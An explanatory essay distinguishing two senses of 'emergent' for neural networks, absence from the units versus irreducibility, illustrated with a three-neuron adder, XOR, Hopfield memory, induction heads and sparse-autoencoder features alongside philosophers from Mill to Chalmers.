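# What "emergent" means for neural networks: irreducible to the parts, or absent from the parts

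## Units, networks and the two meanings of "emergent"

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using many small calculating parts, called units or artificial neurons. Philosophers and engineers often call the abilities of such networks emergent, but they do not always mean the same thing. Some people who say "the network's ability to add is emergent" mean that the ability is absent from the parts, since no neuron in the network can add. Others mean that the ability is irreducible to what the neurons do, so that even from a complete description of every neuron and connection, one could not derive that the network adds. Absence is a modest claim and usually easy to check, whereas irreducibility is a very strong claim to make about a computer program.

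An ability can be absent from every part of a network and still be reducible to those parts, and a network of three neurons is enough to show this. People easily mistake absence for irreducibility because an ability that none of the parts has seems to have come from somewhere else.

### An adder made of three neurons

A unit takes in some numbers x1, ..., xn and puts out one number y:

y = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn + b)

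Each w is a weight that sets how strongly, and in which direction, its input counts. The bias b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The activation function f is a fixed rule for turning the total into the output. A common choice replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The adder needs only a cruder rule, in which f gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

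A network of three units can add two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1, and give the sum in binary, where zero, one and two are 00, 01 and 10. Unit A computes f(x1 + x2 − 0.5), which is 1 when at least one input is 1. Unit B computes f(x1 + x2 − 1.5), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Unit C computes f(A − B − 0.5), which is 1 when A is 1 and B is 0. B is the left digit of the sum and C is the right digit.

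| Inputs | A | B | C | Answer (B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

None of these units can add on its own, because a unit that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot distinguish three possible sums, whatever its weights. Yet the table shows that the ability follows entirely from three formulas and the wiring between them. The ability to add is therefore emergent in this network if "emergent" means absent from the units, but not if it means irreducible to them.

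Nobody could write out the table for a network with billions of weights, as one can for three neurons. This greatly limits what a person can follow, but the three-neuron network is still a counterexample. If a property's absence from the parts were enough to make it irreducible, that would hold for every network, however small. A property is reducible in principle when it follows from a complete description of the parts and their relations, however much work the derivation takes.

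A single unit with no activation function, both weights set to 1 and a bias of 0 returns x1 + x2, so it is not strictly true that no neuron can add. The claim does hold for a more specific ability, taking in digits and putting out the digits of their sum. People who call a network's arithmetic emergent nearly always mean this ability, but the example shows that whether a unit "has" an ability depends on how precisely one describes it.

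### From neurons to a language model

Larger networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the result. One run through the layers from input to output is called a forward pass. The adder above completes a forward pass in two steps, computing A and B first and then C. The networks behind today's chatbots also contain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. "Unit" therefore means the lowest-level part under discussion, which is one artificial neuron unless someone specifies an attention head or a feature (a pattern of activity across many neurons).

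Somebody chose the adder's weights by hand. In a large network a training procedure sets them, and it starts from random values. The engineers define a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that really came next: about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Calculus then yields, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

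new w = old w − (step size) × (rate of change of the loss with w)

The procedure repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Addition need not appear in it as a rule or a goal. If a model trained on ordinary text can add, that is because some of the text contained sums, and weights that produce correct sums predict such text better. The lack of an explicit rule or goal is one reason people readily think of these systems as "emergent", but what the designers intended doesn't determine whether the finished ability reduces to the units.

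A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A forward pass takes the tokens so far and computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. A surrounding program picks one, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the forward pass again. So when a model completes "27 + 35 =" with "62", it produces the answer in one forward pass if "62" is a single token in its vocabulary, and in two if "6" and "2" are separate tokens. Saying that the model can add means that it correctly completes a wide range of such sums, most of which were not in its training data.

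### Levels, and what a gas has that its molecules lack

Talk of emergence presupposes levels of description, which are easier to see in a gas than in a network. NASA's introduction to the kinetic theory of gases describes studying a gas through the small-scale action of its molecules or through the large-scale action of the gas as a whole. Each molecule has mass, momentum and energy, but pressure is a property of the gas. A molecule strikes the container wall in separate collisions, and only a great many collisions together produce a steady push. The OpenStax physics textbook explains pressure as the average force per unit area from all these collisions.

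The derivation is short. Let a molecule of mass m move back and forth at speed v between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. Each time it bounces off one of these walls it passes on momentum of 2mv, and it returns to the same wall after a time of 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is the first quantity divided by the second, or mv²/L. Sum this over N molecules, divide by the wall's area L², and the pressure comes out as N times m times the average of v², divided by the volume of the box. (This treats the molecules as mostly missing each other, which is close enough for a thin gas.)

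No single molecule has pressure, yet the pressure of a gas follows from its molecules. Cosma Shalizi uses this example in his notebook entry *Emergent Properties*. In what he calls the weakest sense of the word, an emergent property arises from the interaction of lower-level entities, none of which show it. He thinks emergence in this sense is compatible with any reductionism worth having, since one can explain the pressure of a gas entirely from its molecules and even predict it well in advance.

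In *Phenomenal Emergence*, Stephan (2004) makes the same distinction more formally, and neural networks are among his examples. He calls a property systemic if the system has it and no proper part of the system does. Pattern recognition is systemic because a network can recognise patterns and no single unit can. He treats irreducibility as a separate thesis that one may add or leave out. He finds emergence without irreducibility a common view among cognitive scientists, and attributes it to David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who did much to revive neural networks in the 1980s.

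The mass of a gas is the sum of the masses of its molecules, wherever the molecules are. A property like this, a sum or average that does not depend on arrangement, is aggregative. Pressure is nearly aggregative too, given the molecules' speeds. The adder's ability to add, however, depends on how its units are connected. Swapping the two connections into unit C, so that the weight of 1 applies to B and the weight of −1 to A, makes C give 0 for every input. The network still has the same three units, weights and biases, but it can no longer add 0 and 1. Deriving the ability from the parts therefore also requires the wiring, which a reductionist explanation may include.

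Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when they cannot differ unless the lower-level ones differ too. Two boxes of the same shape, holding the same molecules in the same motion, cannot differ in pressure, though many other arrangements of molecules give that same pressure. Likewise, two networks with identical weights and wiring compute the same outputs from the same inputs. When a chatbot answers the same question in two ways, this is normally because tokens are chosen at random. Networks with different weights may also compute the same function, such as addition. For instance, changing unit B's bias from −1.5 to −1.2 leaves every row of the table unchanged.

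If higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones, the two vary together, but it may still be impossible to work out the higher from the lower. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, even accounts on which emergent properties bring fundamentally new powers typically accept some form of supervenience. On these accounts, the connection usually holds only because of the laws of nature, while on more modest accounts it would hold under any laws. So showing that a network's abilities supervene on its weights rules out very little.

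### Mill, Lewes and a phrase in the encyclopedias

The confusion of absence with irreducibility is older than the word "emergent". In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways that causes combine. In mechanics the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. In chemistry the joint effect is not such a sum. Mill's example is water, in which he found no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. He called the laws of such combinations heteropathic and thought that life depends on them.

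So far Mill has been discussing whether effects add up, but he then turns to the tongue, which is made of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances. He argues that no knowledge of their properties could ever let us predict that a tongue can taste, unless gelatine or fibrin could themselves taste. His reason is that a conclusion cannot contain an elementary fact that was missing from the premises. He is treating a property's absence from the parts as proof that it cannot be derived from them. The adder is a counterexample, because no premise about A, B or C mentions a unit that adds, yet the premises imply that the network adds. Mill can be defended if he meant the properties of the ingredients without their arrangement. He would then be right about the tongue, just as a list of three neurons does not imply addition, but his argument would not rule out a derivation that includes the arrangement.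 He was more optimistic about chemistry, where he hoped that someone would one day find the laws by which the properties of compounds depend on those of their elements.

The term comes from the philosopher and critic George Henry Lewes, who used it in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875). A resultant is a sum or difference of the forces that produce it, and one can trace each force in it. An emergent arises from causes of different kinds, in a form that does not show them at work, and is not reducible to their sum or difference. "Reducible" has a narrow arithmetical meaning here. Unit B's output is neither the sum nor the difference of the network's two inputs, but anyone can calculate it from them. Lewes also regarded the label as provisional. He wrote that perhaps a mathematical formula would some day express how oxygen and hydrogen become water, and "till then we must regard the water as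 an emergent". His term therefore refers both to the effect's unlikeness to its causes and to our inability to follow the process.

Reference works have also mixed the two meanings. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gave a rough shared meaning of the term, on which emergent entities arise out of more fundamental ones and yet are "'novel' or 'irreducible'" with respect to them, though it immediately added that both words are slippery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* has a section headed "Novelty as Irreducibility and Downward Causation", although the same section explains that the weight of a whole can be novel, since no part has that weight, and still be just a sum. The current Stanford entry is more careful and lists novelty and irreducibility as separate options, alongside non-aggregativity and non-linearity. But a reader who sees "novel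 or irreducible" in a definition will naturally read the two words as synonyms, and so assume that any new property of the whole is irreducible.

Absence and irreducibility are not the only candidates, either. Writers on neural networks use "emergent" in at least five senses:

- In the absence sense, a property of the network is emergent if no unit has it.
- In the non-reducibility sense, it is emergent if nobody could derive it, even in principle, from the units and their relations, an idea that philosophers associate with C. D. Broad and David Chalmers.
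- In the simulation sense, it is emergent if one can derive it from the parts and their rules, but only by running them step by step; the philosopher Mark Bedau's name for this is "weak emergence".
- In the effective-description sense, it is emergent if a few higher-level variables predict the system without the low-level detail.
- In the scale sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which is the usage that Jason Wei and colleagues made standard in machine learning.

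## Emergent as absent from every unit

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls the absence sense nominal emergence. A property of a whole is nominally emergent when it is a kind of property that the parts cannot have. A cup of water is fluid and transparent, and a single water molecule can be neither. This is stricter than requiring that no part happens to have the property. A crowd may weigh over a tonne though nobody in it does, but each person has a weight, so the crowd's weight is not a new kind of property.

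Bedau thinks people want to say that emergent phenomena depend on underlying processes and also that they are autonomous from them. These claims sound contradictory, but nominal emergence makes them compatible. The whole depends on its parts because it consists of them, and it is autonomous because some descriptions are true of it and of none of its parts. The best argument for using "emergent" in this way is that it doesn't require believing in new forces or in gaps in the explanation. A neuron multiplies, adds and applies a fixed rule, while the network translates French, and "emergent" is a convenient word for that difference.

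An explainer by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University states that "Every ability and internal property that a neural network attains is emergent". It reasons that developers design only a simple structure and a training algorithm, and nobody enters by hand the fact that apples grow on trees. A car, by contrast, can be more or less explained part by part by its makers. The explainer also says that a network's behaviour is very hard, though not necessarily impossible, to predict from its millions or billions of parameters (the weights and biases). These reasons have little to do with whether an ability is absent from every unit.

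CSET calls an ability emergent when nobody designed it and it is hard to foresee. This is different from being absent from every unit, and an ability can have either property without the other. Someone deliberately chose the adder's weights, yet none of its units can add. Training can also produce a single unit that tracks something nobody asked for, as happened in 2017 with a network trained on product reviews. Even if one accepts CSET's account of design, one still has to check each network to see whether an ability is absent from its units.

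### XOR with three units

The smallest standard case in which one can prove absence is exclusive or, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is the adder again, with only the right-hand digit of its answer read off. Here h1 and h2 are the adder's units A and B, and step is its activation function:

h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

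Engineers call h1 and h2 hidden units because they stand between the inputs and the output.

| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Could one unit do this alone, with better weights? Suppose that step(w1x1 + w2x2 + b) computes XOR.

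1. It gives 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0.
2. It gives 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0.
3. No number is both above zero and not above zero, so no such weights exist.

This result is stronger than the one about addition, which relied on a unit having too few possible outputs. XOR needs only two outputs, and a single unit still fails to compute it. The proof covers every choice of weights, so it shows that a single unit cannot compute XOR, as Bedau's definition requires.

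As with the adder, the table is also a full derivation of the ability, and it takes twelve applications of the step rule.

The proof depends on the kind of unit. If the activation function gave 1 only for totals between 0.5 and 1.5, one unit with both weights at 1 and no bias would compute XOR, since the four possible inputs give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2. An ability that is absent from one type of unit can therefore be present in a unit with a different activation function.

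### A memory with no output unit

The XOR network's answer appears at a single output unit, but the physicist John Hopfield described a network whose answer does not appear in any one place, in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). He noted that large numbers of interacting atoms produce magnetic domains and that moving fluids produce vortices. He asked whether large numbers of simple neurons might likewise produce something useful for computing, without anybody planning a circuit. His example was a memory that returns a full bibliographic reference when given a fragment of it, even a misspelt one.

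The network has N units, each connected to all the others. Vi, the state of unit i, is 0 or 1, and a memory is a pattern of N zeros and ones. To store a set of patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to

Tij = Σ (2Vi − 1)(2Vj − 1), summed over the stored patterns,

with no connection from a unit to itself. Each factor in brackets is +1 for a unit that is on and −1 for a unit that is off. The weight therefore gains 1 for every pattern in which the two units agree and loses 1 for every pattern in which they differ. After that the network runs by itself. At random moments each unit adds up the weights from those other units that are on, and switches on if the total is above zero or off if it is below.

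Suppose a network has eight units and stores one pattern, 11110000. The weights are +1 between units in the same half of the pattern and −1 between units in different halves. The network starts from a damaged cue, 11101000, in which unit 4 is wrongly off and unit 5 is wrongly on. Unit 4 receives +1 from each of units 1, 2 and 3 and −1 from unit 5, for a total of 2, so it switches on. Unit 5 then receives −1 from each of the first four units and switches off. The inputs to the other units leave their states unchanged, so the network has recovered the pattern.

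To show that such a network must settle, Hopfield defined a quantity analogous to energy:

E = −½ Σ TijViVj, summed over all i and j that are not equal.

When unit i changes its state by ΔVi, the energy changes by

ΔE = −ΔVi × (the total arriving at unit i).

A unit switches on only if its total is positive and off only if its total is negative, so ΔE is negative for every switch. (This requires the weight from i to j to equal the weight from j to i, which the storage rule ensures.) In the example, E goes from 0 to −2 to −6. Since each switch lowers E and the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing. If the network stores few enough patterns, they are among the states where it can stop.

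Hopfield's rule of thumb is that a network of N units can store about 0.15N patterns. When the network is in one of its stored states, that pattern contributes a signal of about N/2 to a unit's total, in the right direction. The other patterns add noise with a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2), where n is the number of patterns. With 100 units and 5 patterns, the signal is about 50 and the noise about 14. With 15 patterns, the noise rises to about 26 and recall starts to fail. In Hopfield's simulations of 100 units, 5 patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half the patterns settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to something quite different.

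He also tested damaged cues, using 30 units and 5 patterns. The network reached the nearest memory more than 90 per cent of the time with up to five digits wrong, and about 20 per cent of the time with twelve wrong.

No unit in this network stores a whole pattern. Each unit holds one digit of it, and each weight is a sum over all the memories, so no connection belongs to any one of them. The absence is more thorough than in the XOR network, where the output unit shows the whole answer. The derivation also takes less work, since the energy argument covers networks of any size without a table of 2 to the power N states. Hopfield used the words "emergent" and "spontaneously" freely in a paper that explains how the memory works. According to *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, biophysicists have since applied the model to cell identity and self-assembling structures,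 and its close relationship to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, has revived interest in it.

### Is parameter count emergent too?

Bedau says the "greatest weakness" of nominal emergence is its breadth. In his example, being a circle is nominally emergent because a circle consists of points and a point has no shape. But anyone who knows that all the points are equally far from a centre can deduce that they form a circle, and few people would call that emergence.

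Even a network's parameter count can be emergent on the definition used here. The XOR network has nine parameters, six weights and three biases, but each of its units has only three. Having nine parameters is therefore absent from every unit. The term then applies equally to translating French and to having nine parameters, so it conveys little. In *Emergent Properties*, Cosma Shalizi likewise counts even the number of molecules in a gas as emergent in his weakest sense. Bedau's version does somewhat better, because units have parameter counts too and nine is not a new kind of property, but this reasoning doesn't exclude the circle.

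The philosopher William Wimsatt offers a way to tighten this sense of "emergent" in *Aggregativity* (1997). He observes that most scientists call a property of a system emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and that this is consistent with reduction. He therefore sets out four tests for whether organisation makes no difference to a property. A property that passes all four is a mere aggregate, and one that fails any of them is emergent to that extent.

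| Test | Parameter count | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement: does the property survive when parts change places? | Yes, the count is still nine | No, exchanging the hidden units' outgoing weights makes the output 0 for every input |
| Size: does adding or removing a part change only the amount? | Yes, the count goes up or down | No, without h2 the network computes OR, and without h1 it always gives 0 |
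| Regrouping: does the property survive when one splits the system into groups and recombines them differently? | Yes, 3 + 3 + 3 and 6 + 3 both make nine | No, no two of the units compute XOR, and recombining them works only if every connection returns to its place |
| Linearity: do the parts contribute without helping or hindering one another? | Yes, each parameter adds one | No, h2 cancels the effect of h1 when both inputs are 1 |

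The rearrangement test gives the clearest result. As with the adder, the network still has the same nine numbers after the exchange, but it no longer has the ability.

The table slightly overstates how well the parameter count passes Wimsatt's tests. Removing h2 leaves the output unit with a weight that multiplies nothing. Deleting that weight too lowers the count by four, although h2 had only three parameters of its own. This complication disappears if the parts are the individual weights and biases, because each adds exactly one to the total. Wimsatt recognizes that a property may pass his tests under one division of the system into parts and fail them under another, and he warns against carrying a result over from one division to the next.

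These four tests only partly keep the absence sense from being trivial. They rule out totals and averages, which were the embarrassing cases, but little else, since hardly any property passes all four. In Wimsatt's table of examples, mass is the only real aggregate. Even the volume of a mixture fails, because dissolving one substance in another can change how much room they take up. Nearly everything a network does depends on its wiring, and so will count as emergent.

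The tests are more useful for describing how a property depends on the parts than for sorting properties into two groups. XOR fails all four tests. The capacity of Hopfield's memory roughly passes the size test, since it grows in proportion to the number of units. His network also keeps working after crude changes that would break XOR. When he replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, the network still recalled patterns, though it made about as many errors with 9 patterns as it had made with 12 before.

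Wimsatt and Bedau disagree about the easy cases. Bedau follows the tradition of calling a property resultant, and so not really emergent, if one can predict and explain it from the components. On that view, the circle and XOR are both resultant. Wimsatt counts a property as emergent if it depends on how the parts are arranged. His example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor in the right way to a voltage source. None of these components oscillates alone, and one can calculate the circuit's frequency from their properties using standard circuit theory. He considers this an obvious case of emergence and therefore rejects any definition that ties emergence to irreducibility. The dispute is largely about which cases to call emergent, since neither doubts the circuit theory.

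### Carrying an answer and computing it

The last column of the XOR table is the activity of a single unit, and it matches XOR in every row. An experimenter who recorded only from that unit while varying x1 and x2 would have good reason to report an XOR neuron. This calls into question the argument's assumption so far that XOR is absent from the units.

The experimenter would be right that XOR can be read off the unit's activity, but wrong to conclude that the unit computes XOR. The unit computes a much simpler function of h1 and h2, giving 1 when h1 is on and h2 is off. If it received x1 and x2 directly, no weights would make it compute XOR, by the three-line proof.

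Whether an ability is absent from every unit depends on what it means for a unit to have an ability. If a unit has an ability when it carries the answer, then XOR is present in a unit, and so is almost any ability whose result appears at a single output. But when a language model completes "27 + 35 =" with the single token "62", the output for that token is the highest, and nobody would conclude that this output can add. If instead a unit has an ability only when it can compute the answer unaided from the network's inputs, then almost every ability is absent from every unit, because a unit can only apply a fixed function to a weighted sum.

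Defenders of the absence sense need the computing version, but it makes absence close to automatic. The carrying version leaves more to find out, because nobody knows beforehand whether one unit in a trained network carries a given piece of information, whether a thousand units carry it jointly, or how early in the network it appears. Measures of how much units predict individually and together can quantify this. In Hopfield's memory, unusually, absence holds on both versions, because a unit neither computes a stored pattern nor carries more than one digit of it.

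### One neuron and one weight

The best-known example of a unit that carries more information than anybody expected comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The paper describes a network trained to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of Amazon product reviews. Training on 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes, took about a month on four graphics processors. The network was recurrent, meaning that it processed text one byte at a time and updated a single layer of 4,096 units with each byte. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

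The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 values that the network held after reading a review, this time using labelled reviews. One unit stood out, and its values on film reviews from the IMDB website fell into two well-separated clumps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on that unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

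They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At +1 the network wrote mostly glowing reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, although some of the negative reviews still contained a cheerful sentence. So the unit's value affects the sentiment of what the network writes, rather than only correlating with it.

If having an ability means carrying the answer, the sentiment unit is a counterexample to the claim that a trained network's abilities are always absent from its units. If it means computing the answer, the unit is not a counterexample, because each unit in such a network receives the previous state of the whole layer at every byte, so the sentiment unit's value depends on the other 4,095. Without them, it couldn't tell "not bad at all" from "bad". The accuracy figures compare this unit alone with the whole layer, so they don't show how well the other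 units would do without it. The finding also fits CSET's sense of emergence, since nobody designed the unit or expected it.

In 2024 Yu and colleagues found individual weights, which they called super weights, whose removal ruins a large language model. This looks even more like an ability located in a tiny part. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) retested the claim. Setting such weights to zero does critical damage in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two language models whose training is open to inspection. But the effect does not extend to all modern models, at least when one searches for super weights by their size. Removing the largest weights from two models had no effect on any of three measures. The original method looked instead for spikes in the network's activity, and the 2026 paper concludes that the pattern of those spikes, which differs between model families,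 is what matters.

Even where the finding holds, it concerns what a model needs, and a part can be necessary for an ability without having it. A weight multiplies one number by another and cannot in any sense speak English. In the XOR network, removing h1 makes the output 0 for every input, yet h1 computes only OR. Removing parts can show which ones an ability depends on, but it cannot by itself show that those parts have the ability.

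### Two attention heads

Attention heads, as well as neurons, can be treated as the lowest-level parts of a network. They do much of the computation in transformers, and the induction head is a well-understood case in which two of them together do what neither does alone. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2021 in small models that had attention heads but no ordinary neurons.

If a text mentions someone called Marta Quill and later contains "Marta" again, "Quill" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never occurred in the training data. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one, then copies information mostly from the positions whose keys match the query.

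At the second "Marta", a single head in the first layer can find the first "Marta" because the words match, but copying from there yields "Marta" again. The word it should copy is one place later, and nothing at that position records which word came before it.

Two heads in successive layers solve this as follows:

1. A head in the first layer copies information from each position to the next. The position of "Quill" now contains a record that the preceding word was "Marta".
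2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer matches its query against those records. It finds the position whose preceding word was "Marta", which is the position of "Quill", and copies "Quill" forward as the prediction.

The order of the two heads matters. They would fail if placed in the same layer, because heads in the same layer cannot use one another's results. The ability is therefore emergent by Wimsatt's rearrangement test, and as with XOR, one can follow every step.

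The terminology can be misleading, though. People usually call only the later head an "induction head", and say that a model "has an induction head" that completes repeated sequences. As with the XOR neuron, they credit the part where the answer appears. But the later head would have nothing to match without the earlier one, which is called the previous-token head.

### Features as units

The sentiment neuron turned out to be unusual among neurons in language models. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) reviews the evidence that individual neurons in these models rarely correspond to a single concept. They are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons.

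Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Draw their activities as the two axes of a plane, and let three features be three arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of the neurons' activities, each multiplied by the matching number in the feature's arrow. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. An activation function that turns negative totals into zero removes the two false readings, so two neurons can represent three features. The readings are less accurate when features occur together. If the first and second are both active, each reads 0.5 rather than 1, so the scheme suits features that are rarely active at the same time. The first neuron's activity changes with all three features, which is why looking at one neuron is unhelpful.

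To recover the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. The autoencoder passes that activity through a middle layer of tens of thousands or even millions of units and learns to reproduce it at its output. A penalty on the middle layer's total activity pushes the autoencoder to use only a few of these units at a time. Many of them then respond to something a person can name. Grindrod recounts a famous example from 2024, in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model. When they forced the feature to be strongly active, the model's output was only about the bridge and even identified the model as the bridge. Grindrod cautions that such demonstrations are somewhat artificial, because they push a feature well beyond its usual level and often break the model.

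In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and their colleagues traced how features affect one another. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for capitals and for states, then one for Texas, and these raised the probability of "Austin". They traced these effects using a modified autoencoder that stands in for parts of the original model. Grindrod says only that diagrams of such effects go "some way" towards an explanation.

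Some abilities that count as emergent when the units are neurons no longer count when the units are features. Typically, no single neuron can recognise a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, but one feature can. Answering the question about Dallas is still emergent, because no feature in the chain can do it alone. The Texas feature does not supply a capital, and the feature for capitals does not specify a state.

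| Unit | Something that a single unit carries or does | Something that takes several units |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The sentiment of a review (2017 network) | Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Attention head | Copying information from the previous word | Completing a repeated name |
| Feature | Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge | Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas |

Features often explain a model's behaviour better than neurons do. This is some reason to treat features as the natural units, and neurons as an accident of engineering, when judging whether a concept is absent from every unit. But researchers look for features because they want units that correspond to recognisable concepts, and the sparsity penalty favours such patterns, so it is not very surprising that concepts are present in single features. A feature is also a pattern across many neurons, so saying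 that a feature carries a concept is another way of saying that many neurons carry it together.

A single weight only multiplies, so every ability is absent from parts that small, but no ability is absent if the whole network counts as one part. The claim that an ability is absent from every unit is therefore incomplete until someone chooses the units, and it is more informative to ask how large a part must be to have the ability. Completing a repeated name takes about two heads. In a 2017 network, one neuron was enough for the sentiment of a product review, if carrying the answer counts as having the ability. In Hopfield's memory, the size depends on how much loss of recall is acceptable, since a smaller part of the network still recalls some patterns, but fewer and less reliably.

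## Emergent as not reducible to the components

No unit computes XOR on its own, but the ability to compute it follows from three units and their wiring. XOR is therefore not emergent in the non-reducibility sense, which requires that nobody could derive the ability from the components, even in principle.

The classic version of this idea comes from C. D. Broad, a British philosopher who asked whether chemical compounds and living things obey laws of their own. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, considers a whole made of parts A, B and C in a relation R. Its behaviour is emergent if nobody could deduce it from complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes". Broad accepts that the parts and their arrangement determine how the whole behaves, but he claims that nobody could work out this behaviour without observing a whole of that kind.

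Broad argues that explaining a whole from its parts requires knowing both how the parts behave separately and the law by which their separate behaviours combine. Neither implies the other, even for two taps that fill one tank. If both taps draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the water may change volume as it mixes. When the two flows do simply add up, people learn this from experience.

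A clock and silver chloride therefore differ in where the law of combination comes from. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave from its construction and from mechanics learnt on other objects. But as far as anyone knew in 1925, nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride by studying silver, chlorine and their other compounds. They had to examine silver chloride itself. If that could never change, the law linking the elements to the compound would be an ultimate one. Broad called this type of law trans-ordinal because it connects one level of organisation with the next.

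Broad distinguishes emergence from mere difficulty of calculation. He imagines, in place of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and can see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce everything about ammonia except its smell. If chemistry is emergent, the archangel has to examine samples, just as people do.

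Broad admitted that he had no conclusive example of emergence, and the one he took from chemistry did not hold up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Emergent Properties*, emergentism lost popularity soon after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between levels.

Stephan finds two kinds of irreducibility in Broad's definition. In the first, the parts behave differently in the whole than their behaviour in simpler settings would suggest. In the second, even someone who knew exactly how the parts behave in the whole could not deduce that the whole has the property. Broad thought that chemistry and life could be irreducible only in the first way, but that smells and colours are irreducible in the second.

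A network of artificial neurons cannot be irreducible in the first way. However large the network, each unit applies the same formula to its inputs as it would on its own, and units combine only by passing their outputs to other units. A neural network is therefore like Broad's example of a clock, whose behavior can be deduced from its parts and their arrangement. Whether a property of a network is irreducible in the second way depends on the property.

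### Powers that act downwards

A later definition makes it easier to see how irreducibility goes beyond absence. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, reports four conditions that the philosopher Timothy O'Connor set in 1994. A property of an object is emergent if:

- it supervenes on the properties of the object's parts;
- none of the parts has it;
- it is not a structural property, meaning one that simply consists in the parts having certain properties and a certain arrangement;
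- it has a direct, "downward" influence on how the parts behave.

The second condition is the absence sense. O'Connor presumably added the third and fourth because he thought absence from the parts was not enough. The XOR network's ability meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because it consists in three units having certain weights and connections, and it fails the fourth because it does not act on those units.

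If a network's ability had a downward influence of its own on the units, at some point a unit would give an output that its formula and inputs did not account for. Engineers can record every number in a forward pass and compare it with the value the formula gives, and they would look for a bug if the two differed.

Bedau objects that O'Connor's kind of power is "uncomfortably like magic", because the powers of the parts cannot combine to produce it. He also doubts that any science uses the idea. For evidence that one does, O'Connor and other philosophers kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about twenty-five years old.

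The Stanford entry includes a partial defence. The basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs, so an extra force that appeared only in certain complex systems would not contradict them, but nobody has found one. An emergentist can still hope that one will be discovered in brains. It is much harder to hope for one in a neural network, because people wrote the rules that its units follow, and a chip that broke them would be faulty.

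Another objection, known as collapse, is that any new power of a whole can be redescribed as a power its parts always had but showed only in the right arrangement. Broad anticipated this objection. He thought it made little practical difference whether one says that silver has "latent" properties or that there is an unknown law of combination. Neither description applies to artificial neurons, since a unit's formula already specifies its output for every possible input.

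The philosopher Jaegwon Kim divides the usual claims about emergence into two groups: that emergent properties are novel, unpredictable and irreducible, and that they bring new causal powers into the world. David Chalmers's definition of strong emergence uses only the first group. *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), a workshop text that preceded his 2006 chapter *Strong and weak emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level.

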